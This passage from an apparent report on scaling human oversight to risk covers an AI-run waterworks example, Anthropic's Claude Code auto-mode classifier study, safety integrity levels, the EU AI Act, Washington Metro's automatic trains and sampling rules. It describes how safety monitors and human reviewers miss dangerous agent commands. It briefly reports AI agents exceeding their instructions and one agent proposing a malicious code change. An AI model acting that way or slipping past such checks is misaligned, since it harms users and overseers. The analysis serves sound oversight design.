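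The share of participants who fixed a defect also varied widely, from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, and from 17 per cent among beginners to 57 per cent among advanced programmers. A single catch rate for human review therefore means little without a description of the errors and the reviewers. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, though some of that improvement may have come from practice.

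A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

A much larger study comes from the AI company Anthropic, which makes a coding agent called Claude Code. The agent used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for many subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, sorts actions into safe and unsafe, and blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Most automatic limits apply a fixed rule, but this one relies on a model's judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default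 in Claude Code* (2026) presents the case for the change.

A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew that the study was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

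Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17 per cent of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts stopped it about 5 per cent of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the experiments on vigilance and rare targets, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

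The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, but people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The 13.6 per cent figure is best read as evidence that routine approval can be very weak, but it is a poor guide to what a particular team would catch.

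Figures from ordinary use suggest the same. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But a reviewer who refused 3 per cent of prompts at random would catch 3 per cent of the dangerous ones. Late in a session, the testers caught 5 per cent, which is not much better.

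Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used a model to check sessions flagged by its safety systems for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database. The model found such harm in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and work. Also, if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if the classifier prevented no harm.

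The classifier's 89 per cent should be read with the same caution. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, usually because it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. The company called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and both posts advise people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. In a blog post with the same title as the August announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools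 that could do harm.

### What a second check adds

An obvious response is to keep both the classifier and the person. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. Subtraction gives the remaining figures in the table.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
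| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together they would have stopped 943 commands. Adding a person to the classifier raises the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Two checks are independent if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. If the testers had been independent of the classifier, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, the same 13.6 per cent. They caught six, or 5 per cent. Presumably some dangerous commands look more ordinary than others and get past both. But six is a small number, and Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two that everybody missed could account for the shortfall.

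The combined rate was disappointing mostly because the testers' own catch rate was low. Even with full independence, the combined rate would have reached only 90.5 per cent. Overlap in what two checks miss matters more when both checks are good. Suppose an automatic limit at the waterworks stops 90 of every 100 dangerous doses, and an operator working alone would stop 80. If the two are independent, the operator catches eight of the ten that get past the limit, and two reach the water. But if those ten get past because the chlorine meter reads too low, and the operator relies on the same meter, an equally skilled and attentive operator may catch only one, and nine reach the water.

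The share of errors that get past two checks equals the share that the first check misses, multiplied by the share of those that the second also misses. A reviewer's overall catch rate can therefore mislead, because the value of a second check depends on how well it catches the errors that the first one lets through. The works could catch more of these errors by having the operator test a water sample by hand, which would reveal a faulty meter.

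Adding a second reviewer often helps less than one might hope. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets. One of these, having two people search together, did not help. The only remedy that raised detection was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Two operators who read the same screen and trust the same controller are likely to approve the same mistakes.

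The six extra catches may be an overestimate. The testers in the experiment worked without the classifier. If a reviewer saw only the commands that a classifier had already passed, dangerous ones would be about nine times rarer, and the reviewer would know that the classifier had checked every command. Both changes tend to lower the catch rate. Whether six more catches in about a thousand dangerous commands are worthwhile depends on what the commands could destroy and how many harmless prompts someone must read to find them.

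### How much credit to give a reviewer

In layer of protection analysis, a common method of risk assessment, chemical engineers list the safeguards against an accident and estimate how often each would fail when needed. By convention, they usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails at least one time in ten, and so reduces the risk no more than tenfold. They may not count the response as a safeguard at all if the operator lacks enough time, clear instructions or training, or if the alarm depends on the equipment whose failure caused the danger.

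The catch rate of a check gives its risk reduction factor, which is 1 divided by the share of errors the check misses. A check that catches 90 per cent of errors misses one in ten, so it reduces the risk tenfold.

| Check | Catch rate | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's response to an alarm, usual maximum credit | 90% | 10 times |
| Radiologists, when half the cases had cancer | 88% | 8.3 times |
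| Radiologists, when cancer was rare | 70% | 3.3 times |
| Programmers, silent defects in an agent's code | 39% | 1.7 times |
| Testers, dangerous commands | 13.6% | 1.2 times |
| Testers, commands that the classifier had allowed | 5% | 1.1 times |

The first row is a planning assumption and the others are measurements, all from different tasks. Still, a safety case that gave a tenfold credit to someone who clicks through permission prompts would be badly wrong. An alarm has a large advantage over a permission prompt because it sounds when something seems wrong, whereas the prompt looks the same for a harmless command as for a disastrous one. Similarly, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study readily found the defects that made the checks fail. An alarm loses this advantage if it goes off all the time, as the Therac-25's error messages did.

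People also do better when they are asked about something they can judge. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. The same users can therefore be demanding reviewers, although the 39 per cent is not a catch rate, because nobody planted errors in the plans and users may reject a safe plan as a matter of taste. Plans arrive less often than commands, and users can compare them with what they wanted. A single command may make sense only to someone who has followed the previous twenty.

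Attentive reviewers can stop serious harm. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an AI agent being tested had proposed a malicious change to a public software project, and that the project's maintainer refused it. The maintainer had a specific change to examine, knew the code and had the authority to reject it. A waterworks operator who approves a release of water can be in the same position, provided the request is not one of hundreds of identical ones.

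## Setting the amount of review by risk

The staff at the imagined waterworks can carefully review 120 of the controller's 5,000 daily changes. If they chose these at random, they would spend most of their time on pump speeds and see a hard-to-undo change only about every other day, although the controller makes 20 of them a day. They can do much better by sorting the changes into risk tiers and then deciding how to review each tier.

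### Sorting actions into tiers

Staff can sort kinds of command more easily than individual commands. The controller might send 60 kinds, such as opening the outlet valve or raising the chlorine dose. For each kind, the staff write down the worst harm a wrong command could realistically cause. They then ask how severe it would be, how many people it would affect, whether anyone could undo it and how soon it would be too late to act.

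Severity and the number of people affected determine how much review an action deserves. The higher of the two ratings should set the level of review, because averaging them can hide a severe risk. A change that could kill one patient on home dialysis belongs in a high tier even if it affects nobody else. Reversibility and speed determine when the review has to happen.

| After a wrong action | Suitable check | Example at the waterworks |
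|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the harm | Prior approval of every action | Releasing water into the mains |
| Harm builds up slowly enough for staff to stop it | Live monitoring | Filling a tank with treated water |
| Staff can undo the harm afterwards | Later audit of a sample | Changing the dose in a tank that is still closed |
| Harm follows within seconds | Automatic limit, with an audit of its record | Starting a pump so abruptly that a pipe bursts |

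Staff also have to finish an audit while they can still act on it. They can divert a badly dosed tank only while the water is still in it, so they have to finish auditing the dose changes before anyone approves the tank's release. An audit the next morning could still help staff find faults in the controller, but the water would already have gone to the town.

Staff should rate the risk of each action as though no limit or reviewer could stop it. Otherwise someone might rate a release of water as minor because the outlet valve closes when chlorine is low, and the rating would be wrong if the valve jammed. If staff cannot agree on a tier, the higher one is the safer choice until they know more.

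### Safety integrity levels

Engineers already match the strength of a safeguard to how much risk it has to remove. IEC 61508, an international standard first published in 1998 for electronic safety systems, does this with four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safeguard that has to act no more than about once a year, the level depends on how often it would fail when needed.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Risk reduction |
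|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The engineers start from the hazard. Suppose that without any safeguard, water with too little chlorine would reach the works' outlet once every two years, and that the town will tolerate this once in 1,000 years. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by a factor of 500. If the automatic outlet valve has to provide all of that reduction, it needs to meet SIL 2.

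Now suppose the engineers also count the operator who approves each release, and give that operator the usual maximum credit of a tenfold reduction in risk. The valve then has to supply only a 50-fold reduction, so the works buys a cheaper, weaker SIL 1 valve. But if the operator catches only half of the bad releases, the two safeguards together reduce the risk 100-fold instead of 500-fold, and bad water reaches the outlet once in 200 years. Even this calculation assumes that the operator and the valve fail independently.

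Even with the maximum credit, human review falls just short of SIL 1, and hiring more reviewers is unlikely to raise it to SIL 2. When a hazard requires much more than a tenfold reduction in risk, most of that reduction has to come from automatic limits or a change to the process.

The standard also requires more than a low failure rate. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, but a software mistake is present from the start and may stay hidden until an unusual situation exposes it. The higher levels therefore require stricter methods of specification and testing, and assessors who are more independent. This is one reason AI is hard to fit into the scheme. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

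### Spending 120 reviews a day

At the works, an operator first approves each of the 20 changes that are hard to undo. The staff then review a random sample of 80 of the 480 costly but reversible changes, and use their last 20 reviews on a sample of the 4,500 trivial ones.

Suppose 1 per cent of the costly changes are faulty. The chance that all 80 changes in a day's sample are sound is 0.99^80, or about 45 per cent, so the sample contains at least one faulty change on 55 per cent of days. If reviewers catch half of the faults they see, each reviewed change has a 0.5 per cent chance of being faulty and caught. The chance of catching at least one fault on a given day is then 1 − 0.995^80, or 33 per cent.

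The sample is poor protection against any particular fault. The controller makes 4.8 faulty changes a day in this tier, and the reviewers catch an average of 0.4 of them, or one in 12. But the sample is quite a good way to discover that the controller has started making mistakes. If the fault rate stays at 1 per cent, the reviewers have a 94 per cent chance of catching at least one fault within a week. They can then check every similar change before the affected tanks are released, which protects the town far better than the sample alone.

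The calculation depends on a random sample. If staff review only the morning's changes, they will never see a fault that occurs only when demand rises in the evening.

The next table compares this plan with some alternatives, assuming that 1 per cent of changes in every tier are faulty and that a reviewer catches half of the faults.

| Daily reviews: hard to undo / costly / trivial | Hard-to-undo faults caught | Chance of catching a costly fault that day | Chance of catching a trivial fault that day |
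|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 / 20 | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 10 / 90 / 20 | 25% | 36% | 10% |
| 20 / 100 / 0 | 50% | 39% | 0% |
| 40 / 60 / 20, with each hard-to-undo change checked twice | Up to 75% | 26% | 10% |

Moving ten reviews from the top tier to the middle one barely improves the middle tier. Over a year, the reviewers would catch about 18 more costly faults, which would save about 18 tanks of water, but they would miss about 18 more hard-to-undo faults, such as bad releases.

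Checking the top tier twice is a harder choice. It would stop up to 18 more hard-to-undo faults a year, but the reviewers would miss about 37 more costly ones. That trade is worthwhile if a bad release is more than twice as harmful as a spoiled tank, as it surely is. However, the figure of 18 depends on the second reviewer catching half of what the first one missed. If the second reviewer reads the same screen and catches only a tenth, the second check would stop about four more hard-to-undo faults a year, and the reviewers would still miss about 37 more costly ones.

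The 20 reviews of trivial changes are useful mainly for checking whether the changes are really trivial. They would be hard to justify only by the harm they might prevent.

### How tiering fails

Small actions can add up to a large one. Nobody needs to approve a change in pump speed that increases the flow by 1 per cent. But seventy such increases double the flow, which halves the time the chlorine has to work before the water leaves. A reviewer looking at any one of them would find nothing wrong. Knight Capital's losses built up in the same way, from 4 million trades, none of which could have ruined the firm on its own. The remedy is to give the running total its own tier. An automatic check could add up the changes in flow over a day and require an operator's approval once they exceed 10 per cent.

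Someone has to be able to count the total, though. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can emerge from interactions between AI agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. If an electricity supplier's agent could also shift the works' pumping to cheaper hours, a total that covered only the works' own controller would be too low.

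An action may also be in the wrong tier, often because its risk depends on the circumstances. Slowing a pump is trivial on an ordinary day but could deprive firefighters of water during a large fire. Random review finds such mistakes slowly. If one in 1,000 changes classed as trivial is dangerous, a daily sample of 20 will include one about every 50 days, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. The works can do better by moving classes of action up a tier during fires, floods and repairs. It can also ask two engineers to sort the list separately and discuss every action they placed in different tiers.

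Even regulators find classification difficult. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of which AI systems count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. A system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid's data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. The Commission also exempts a system that warns operators of coming outages, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. But operators who come to rely on the warnings may miss an outage that the system fails to predict.

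Managers can also choose an action's tier to fit the staff they have rather than the risk. Suppose the town grows and the works now makes 50 hard-to-undo changes a day. A manager who cannot hire anyone may be tempted to reclassify 30 of them as reversible, even though they are no easier to undo. The works could instead release water less often from larger tanks, add an automatic limit, or review fewer lower-tier actions to free up staff. If none of these is enough, it should leave the tiers as they are and record how many required reviews it missed, so that whoever sets the budget can see the shortage. It also helps if the people sorting the actions don't yet know how many reviewers are available.

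### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires human oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider, usually the company that develops the system, can build in safeguards or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, though Parasuraman and Manzey's review suggests that awareness alone may achieve little.

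For systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, migration and border authorities.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authorities.

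None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the new dates. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

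The works' AI controller could well count as high-risk, because the Act covers safety components in the supply of water. The Commission's examples include an AI pressure sensor for drinking-water pipes, but none involves chemical dosing. The works might argue that the controller only optimises the process while separate limits keep the water safe. It could not rely on its operators' involvement, because that does not change a system's classification under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines also treat linked systems as one if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts.

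The Act requires effective oversight but does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explores how regulators might check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a facility has a stop button and a trained operator, but regulators need a test with planted errors to find out whether the operator would press the button in time.

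The guidance on industrial AI that CISA published with Australia's ASD and other agencies in December 2025 is voluntary, but more specific about machinery. It says that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. It also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Approving every change would take more than 40 times the works' present reviewing capacity, but CISA also suggests adding points for human intervention through safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state, which is much closer to the tiers described here. The guidance also recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control. For instance, the works could decide in advance to switch back to its old controller if one day's sample contained three faulty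 dose changes.

The UK Parliament's human rights committee proposed new legislation in September 2026. Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises the committee's case for heavier duties on riskier systems and for official approval of some high-risk systems before use. The approval would cover a whole system, not each action it takes. The committee also concluded that having a person in the loop does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee wants reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply a product of the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need the power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's proposals, in which Rijo (2026)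 counted 20 recommendations in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, are not law.

### Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and argued that requiring human oversight could make matters worse if the oversight does not work. Some of the policies restricted fully automated decisions, while others required an official's discretion or "meaningful" human input. Green argued that they mostly relied on people to do things that, according to the research, people cannot do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm's advice is wrong.

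Green went on to argue that an agency can reassure the public about a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word. The algorithm then goes into use with its faults uncorrected, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

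The UK's 2020 school exams illustrate the danger. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Crick cites work by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who list roles for people in the loop besides catching errors, such as slowing a process down, justifying a decision or taking responsibility for it. A benefits officer who rarely overrules an algorithm may still be able to explain a refusal to the person it affects. This is a good reason to keep the officer, but it does not justify counting the officer as protection against wrong refusals.

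Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, so a human reviewer is not supposed to excuse a bad system. The draft guidelines serve the same purpose by not allowing human involvement to change a system's classification. Still, these safeguards depend on how strictly regulators judge whether oversight is effective, and the standards that might guide them are mostly unfinished.

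The EDPS accepts much of Green's diagnosis but would keep the human reviewer. It describes a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but often followed the tool's rating. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default", meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and provide effective oversight on that basis. The EDPS also wants systems to stop or hand over control in conditions they cannot handle, and to give a confidence level and reasons for their output.

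Confidence scores and reasons may not help much if reviewers trust them as readily as they trust the recommendation. The presumption is more useful because it puts the burden of proof on the organisation that relies on the reviewer, as Green wants. It also allows oversight that works. Green's argument is most convincing where a reviewer cannot independently check whether the system is right, as with a prediction that someone will commit a crime. An operator at the waterworks, by contrast, can check the system by taking a sample and measuring the chlorine.

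To apply the presumption, the works would ask what would happen if its operators approved every change. If one in 100 hard-to-undo changes were wrong, the town would have 73 wrong changes a year. If that is too many, the works needs a better controller, stronger automatic limits or measured evidence that its operators catch enough of the errors.

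## Changing the amount of review as the system matures

If the works' operators go a year without finding a fault in any of the 7,300 hard-to-undo changes, someone will propose checking fewer of them. That may be reasonable, since reviewers' time is scarce. But before it cuts any review, the works needs to know whether the controller rarely errs or the operators miss its errors, because either could produce a clean record.

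### What a clean record proves

Assume for now that every wrong change comes to light, and that each change has the same small chance p of being wrong. The chance of seeing no errors in n changes is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 per cent, 100 changes in a row would be free of errors 37 per cent of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence against an error rate of 1 per cent. The usual standard is to reject a value of p only if a clean run that long would happen at most 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that survives this test satisfies

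(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, (1 − p)^n is about 0.05 when pn is about 3. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n cases without an error, the error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand cases without an error show only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent, at that level of confidence.

To show that no more than one hard-to-undo change in 10,000 is wrong, the works would need 30,000 such changes without an error, which would take just over four years. A single error in that time would raise the upper bound on the error rate by more than half, to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of changes.

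The rule also assumes that past cases resemble future ones. Suppose the river floods on ten days a year, during which the controller makes 200 hard-to-undo changes. After a clean year, the works knows only that the controller's error rate in floods is below 1.5 per cent. It cannot rule out the rate of one in 100 that would let dozens of wrong changes through if it lasted. The thousands of clean changes made in ordinary water reveal little about the error rate in floods.

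### When reviewers miss errors

If reviewers catch only a share c of the errors, their chance of finding one in any given case is p × c, and the bound becomes 3/(c × n). At the 13.6 per cent catch rate that Anthropic measured among its paid testers, finding no errors in 1,000 cases establishes only that the error rate is below 3/136, or 2.2 per cent. That is about seven times the bound for perfect reviewers.

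The next table applies the correction to a year in which the works' operators found nothing wrong with any of the 7,300 hard-to-undo changes.

| Operators' catch rate | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong changes a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.04% | 3 |
| 80% | 0.05% | 4 |
| 20% | 0.21% | 15 |
| 13.6% | 0.30% | 22 |

Weak review makes a system look mature. Imagine two waterworks with identical controllers, each of which makes 73 wrong changes a year. Operators who catch 80 per cent find about 58 of them, and operators who catch 20 per cent find about 15. A manager comparing the totals would conclude that the second controller made about a quarter as many wrong changes, and might cut review there first. The operators would then find even fewer, which would seem to justify another cut.

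The manager can avoid this mistake by dividing the number of errors found by a catch rate measured recently with planted errors of the same kind. The estimate is then about 73 for both works. Errors can also be found in other ways, such as when a chemist finds too little chlorine at the farthest tap. In that case, c is the chance that an error is found by any route, so a works that tests its water often can learn more from a quiet year.

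### Switching rules from factory inspection

Factories have long had to decide when a supplier's good record justifies less inspection. The rules in ISO 2859-1, an international standard for inspecting goods in batches, descend from US military sampling tables of the 1940s. An inspector examines a random sample from each batch, and the batch passes if the sample contains few enough faulty items. In the 1999 edition, inspection starts at a normal level. Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size but allows fewer faulty items, while reduced inspection usually cuts the sample to about two-fifths of its normal size.

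The works could adapt these rules to its 480 costly but reversible changes by treating each day's changes as a batch. Under normal review, the staff check 80 changes, and the batch fails if they find two faulty ones. Under tightened review, the batch fails if they find one. Under reduced review, they check only 32 changes.

| Switch | ISO 2859-1 | The waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two batches fail within five or fewer in a row | Two days fail within five |
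| Tightened to normal | Five batches in a row pass | Five days in a row pass |
| Normal to reduced | Typically 10 to 15 good batches in a row, with steady production and the responsible authority's consent | 30 days without a fault, a measured catch rate of at least 50 per cent, and the chief chemist's consent |
| Reduced to normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular | Staff find one fault, or the controller, equipment or river changes |
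| Stop | Five batches fail under tightened inspection | Five days fail under tightened review, or staff find three faults in any one day |

When inspection stops under the standard, the supplier has to improve its process before inspection can resume at the tightened level. The works would go back to its old controller in the meantime.

The rules make reduced inspection much harder to earn than to lose. This suits a waterworks, where needless review wastes some staff time but a missed decline in the system's performance can spoil many tanks. Thirty days with no faults found amount to 2,400 reviews. If reviewers catch half of the faults, the rule of three, corrected for those they miss, gives an upper limit of 0.25 per cent on the fault rate, or about 1.2 faulty changes a day.

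When staff review fewer changes, they take longer to notice that the controller has got worse. If the fault rate rose to 1 per cent, staff who checked 80 changes a day and caught half of the faults would find the first one after about three days on average. With 32 checks a day, they would take nearly a week, and the controller would make about 18 more faulty changes in the meantime. The works can accept that for tanks it can still divert, but not for water that goes to the town, so operators should keep approving all 20 hard-to-undo changes, whatever the controller's record. With 48 fewer reviews a day, they could use some of the time saved to test the water by hand before each release.

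The switching rules also depend on the catch rate. If the fault rate suddenly jumped to 5 per cent, reviewers who checked 80 changes and caught every fault would have a 77 per cent chance of finding at least three faults that day, which would send the works back to its old controller. Reviewers who caught half the faults would have a 32 per cent chance, and reviewers who caught 13.6 per cent would have a 2 per cent chance.

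### What resets the record

A record applies only to one version of a system, working with specific equipment under specific conditions. When any of these changes, the works should return to normal review, or start with tightened review if the change is large.

A new version of the AI model needs a new record even if it does better in the supplier's tests, because it may make different mistakes from the old one. The works also has to know when the version changes, so if the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the contract should forbid updates without notice. New equipment can make a sound controller wrong, as when a replacement pump delivers more chlorine at the same setting. New conditions, such as a flood, a new factory upstream or a town that has grown, can do the same.

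The old record can still be useful. Engineers can feed last year's sensor readings to the new version and compare its choices with the old version's, although this tests the new version only under conditions that occurred last year. The works can also keep separate counts for ordinary water and floodwater, so that it returns to its earlier level of review when the flood ends.

Changes to the reviewers or their tools also matter. If the plant hires new operators or redesigns their screens, the controller's past errors are still informative, but the rate at which staff caught them no longer is.

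### Washington's return to automatic trains

The Metrorail system in Washington, DC, shows how hard it can be to interpret an automated system's record. Its trains ran automatically until a collision killed nine people in 2009. Operators then drove them by hand for 15 years. In automatic train operation (ATO), a computer drives the train and stops it at the platform while an operator stays in the cab. A separate automatic system keeps trains apart. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) needed the agreement of an independent regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), before it could carry passengers in ATO again.

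The commission was concerned about station overruns, in which a train stops beyond the end of the platform. An overrunning train could hit someone working on the track, and its passengers may be unable to use all the doors in an emergency. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation Violations* (2024) reports 144 overruns in 2023 and 155 in the first nine months of 2024, both before the return.

ATO began on the Red Line on 15 December 2024. By late January, there had been 133 overruns on the line, 119 of them in automatic mode, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). WMATA suspected that operators were misusing two buttons, one of which cancelled the next station stop, so it changed their instructions. In February, an inspector made an unannounced visit to a training class to check that the instructors were teaching the change.

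The overruns continued. The WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) for April record 217 overruns in automatic mode since December, compared with 21 in manual mode. The commission refused to let WMATA extend ATO to any other line until the agency had dealt with the hazard.

WMATA presented its side two days later in its *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025). Since December, no train on the Red Line had passed a red signal, while trains on the manually driven lines had done so three times. Passing a red signal is more dangerous than overshooting a platform. Of 674,249 automatic stops, 99.97 per cent had been accurate. Overruns had fallen from 84 in the first month to 46 in the third. WMATA also said that, as far as it knew, no comparable railway treated overruns as safety events.

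The red-signal result was still weak evidence at that point. WMATA's trains make about 1.15 million stops a month, so manually driven trains must have made roughly 3.6 million stops in the same period. If automatic trains had passed red signals as often per stop as manually driven ones, the expected number of events on the Red Line would have been about 0.5, and zero events would have been more likely than not.

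The 99.97 per cent figure means that about one in 3,200 automatic stops was an overrun, a much higher rate than under manual driving. WMATA recorded 90 manual overruns across the system in the same period, or very roughly one in 40,000 stops. Its goal of 99 per cent accuracy would have allowed 11,500 inaccurate stops a month out of 1.15 million. The commission told WMATA that this goal was not a safety threshold.

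The WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) for May list the commission's conditions for agreeing to an expansion. WMATA had to disable the cancel button or produce a schedule for doing so, check that staff followed the rules, and set up a committee to analyse the overruns. In mid-April, WMATA had discovered a problem with an earlier update meant to prevent overruns by its 7000-series railcars. The commission asked for extra protection for track workers, but dropped the request once WMATA showed that the key software changes were still in place.

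The commission approved ATO on the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May 2025. Those lines had 25 overruns in the first ten days, compared with 40 on the Red Line, according to the WMSC's *Minutes* (2025) for June. The commission then approved ATO on the remaining lines, and in June the whole system returned to automatic operation for the first time since 2009, according to METRO Magazine.

Overruns then rose again on the Blue, Orange and Silver lines, although ATO had started better on the Green and Yellow lines. In its annual report, the WMSC (2026) said that it had agreed to ATO line by line and expected WMATA to deal with the increase before asking it to agree to systemwide use.

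After a year of systemwide operation, WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reports that no train in ATO had passed a red signal since June 2025. At the pace of early 2025, the manually driven lines alone would have had about ten such events in a year, so there is now good evidence that ATO helps prevent them, although that estimate is based on only three events. The same update reports an average of 7.5 station overruns a day, or about 2,700 a year, which is 19 times the number in 2023. In April 2025, when only the Red Line ran automatically, WMATA had projected about 360 a year.

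The commission attributes much of the remaining problem to the 7000-series railcars. The WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) for May describe expanding a software update from 32 of these cars to 64 for further evaluation. There were fewer overruns in May than in April, but they were still the most frequently reported type of event. According to the WMSC's *Minutes* (2026) for June, the commissioners thought the update was helping but would not eliminate all overruns.

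ATO has made red-signal errors rarer on Washington's trains but overruns much more common, and a single maturity score would hide that difference. WMATA could reasonably relax its checks for red-signal errors on the main lines while tightening those for overruns. Under the switching rules sketched for the waterworks, the rise in overruns on the last three lines would have led to closer review and, if it continued, a return to manual driving. The commission instead let the trains keep running in ATO while it monitored them and pressed WMATA for repairs.

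Metrorail returns to manual driving when conditions on the track change. When trains in both directions have to share one track, operators must switch out of automatic mode before entering that section. WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) reports that an inspector replayed the records of one such event in August 2025 and found that the operators of all five trains had complied.

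Officials have since advanced a plan that could let computers fully control one of the city's lines, according to the Associated Press's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026). The present record comes from trains with an operator in the cab, so if WMATA removed the operator, it would need new evidence about everything operators now notice or correct.

### Inspecting nuclear plants by their performance

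Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has adjusted how much it inspects each nuclear plant based on the plant's performance. Every plant receives a baseline of inspections, and plants with serious findings or poor performance indicators receive extra ones. In 2026, the NRC reduced the baseline.

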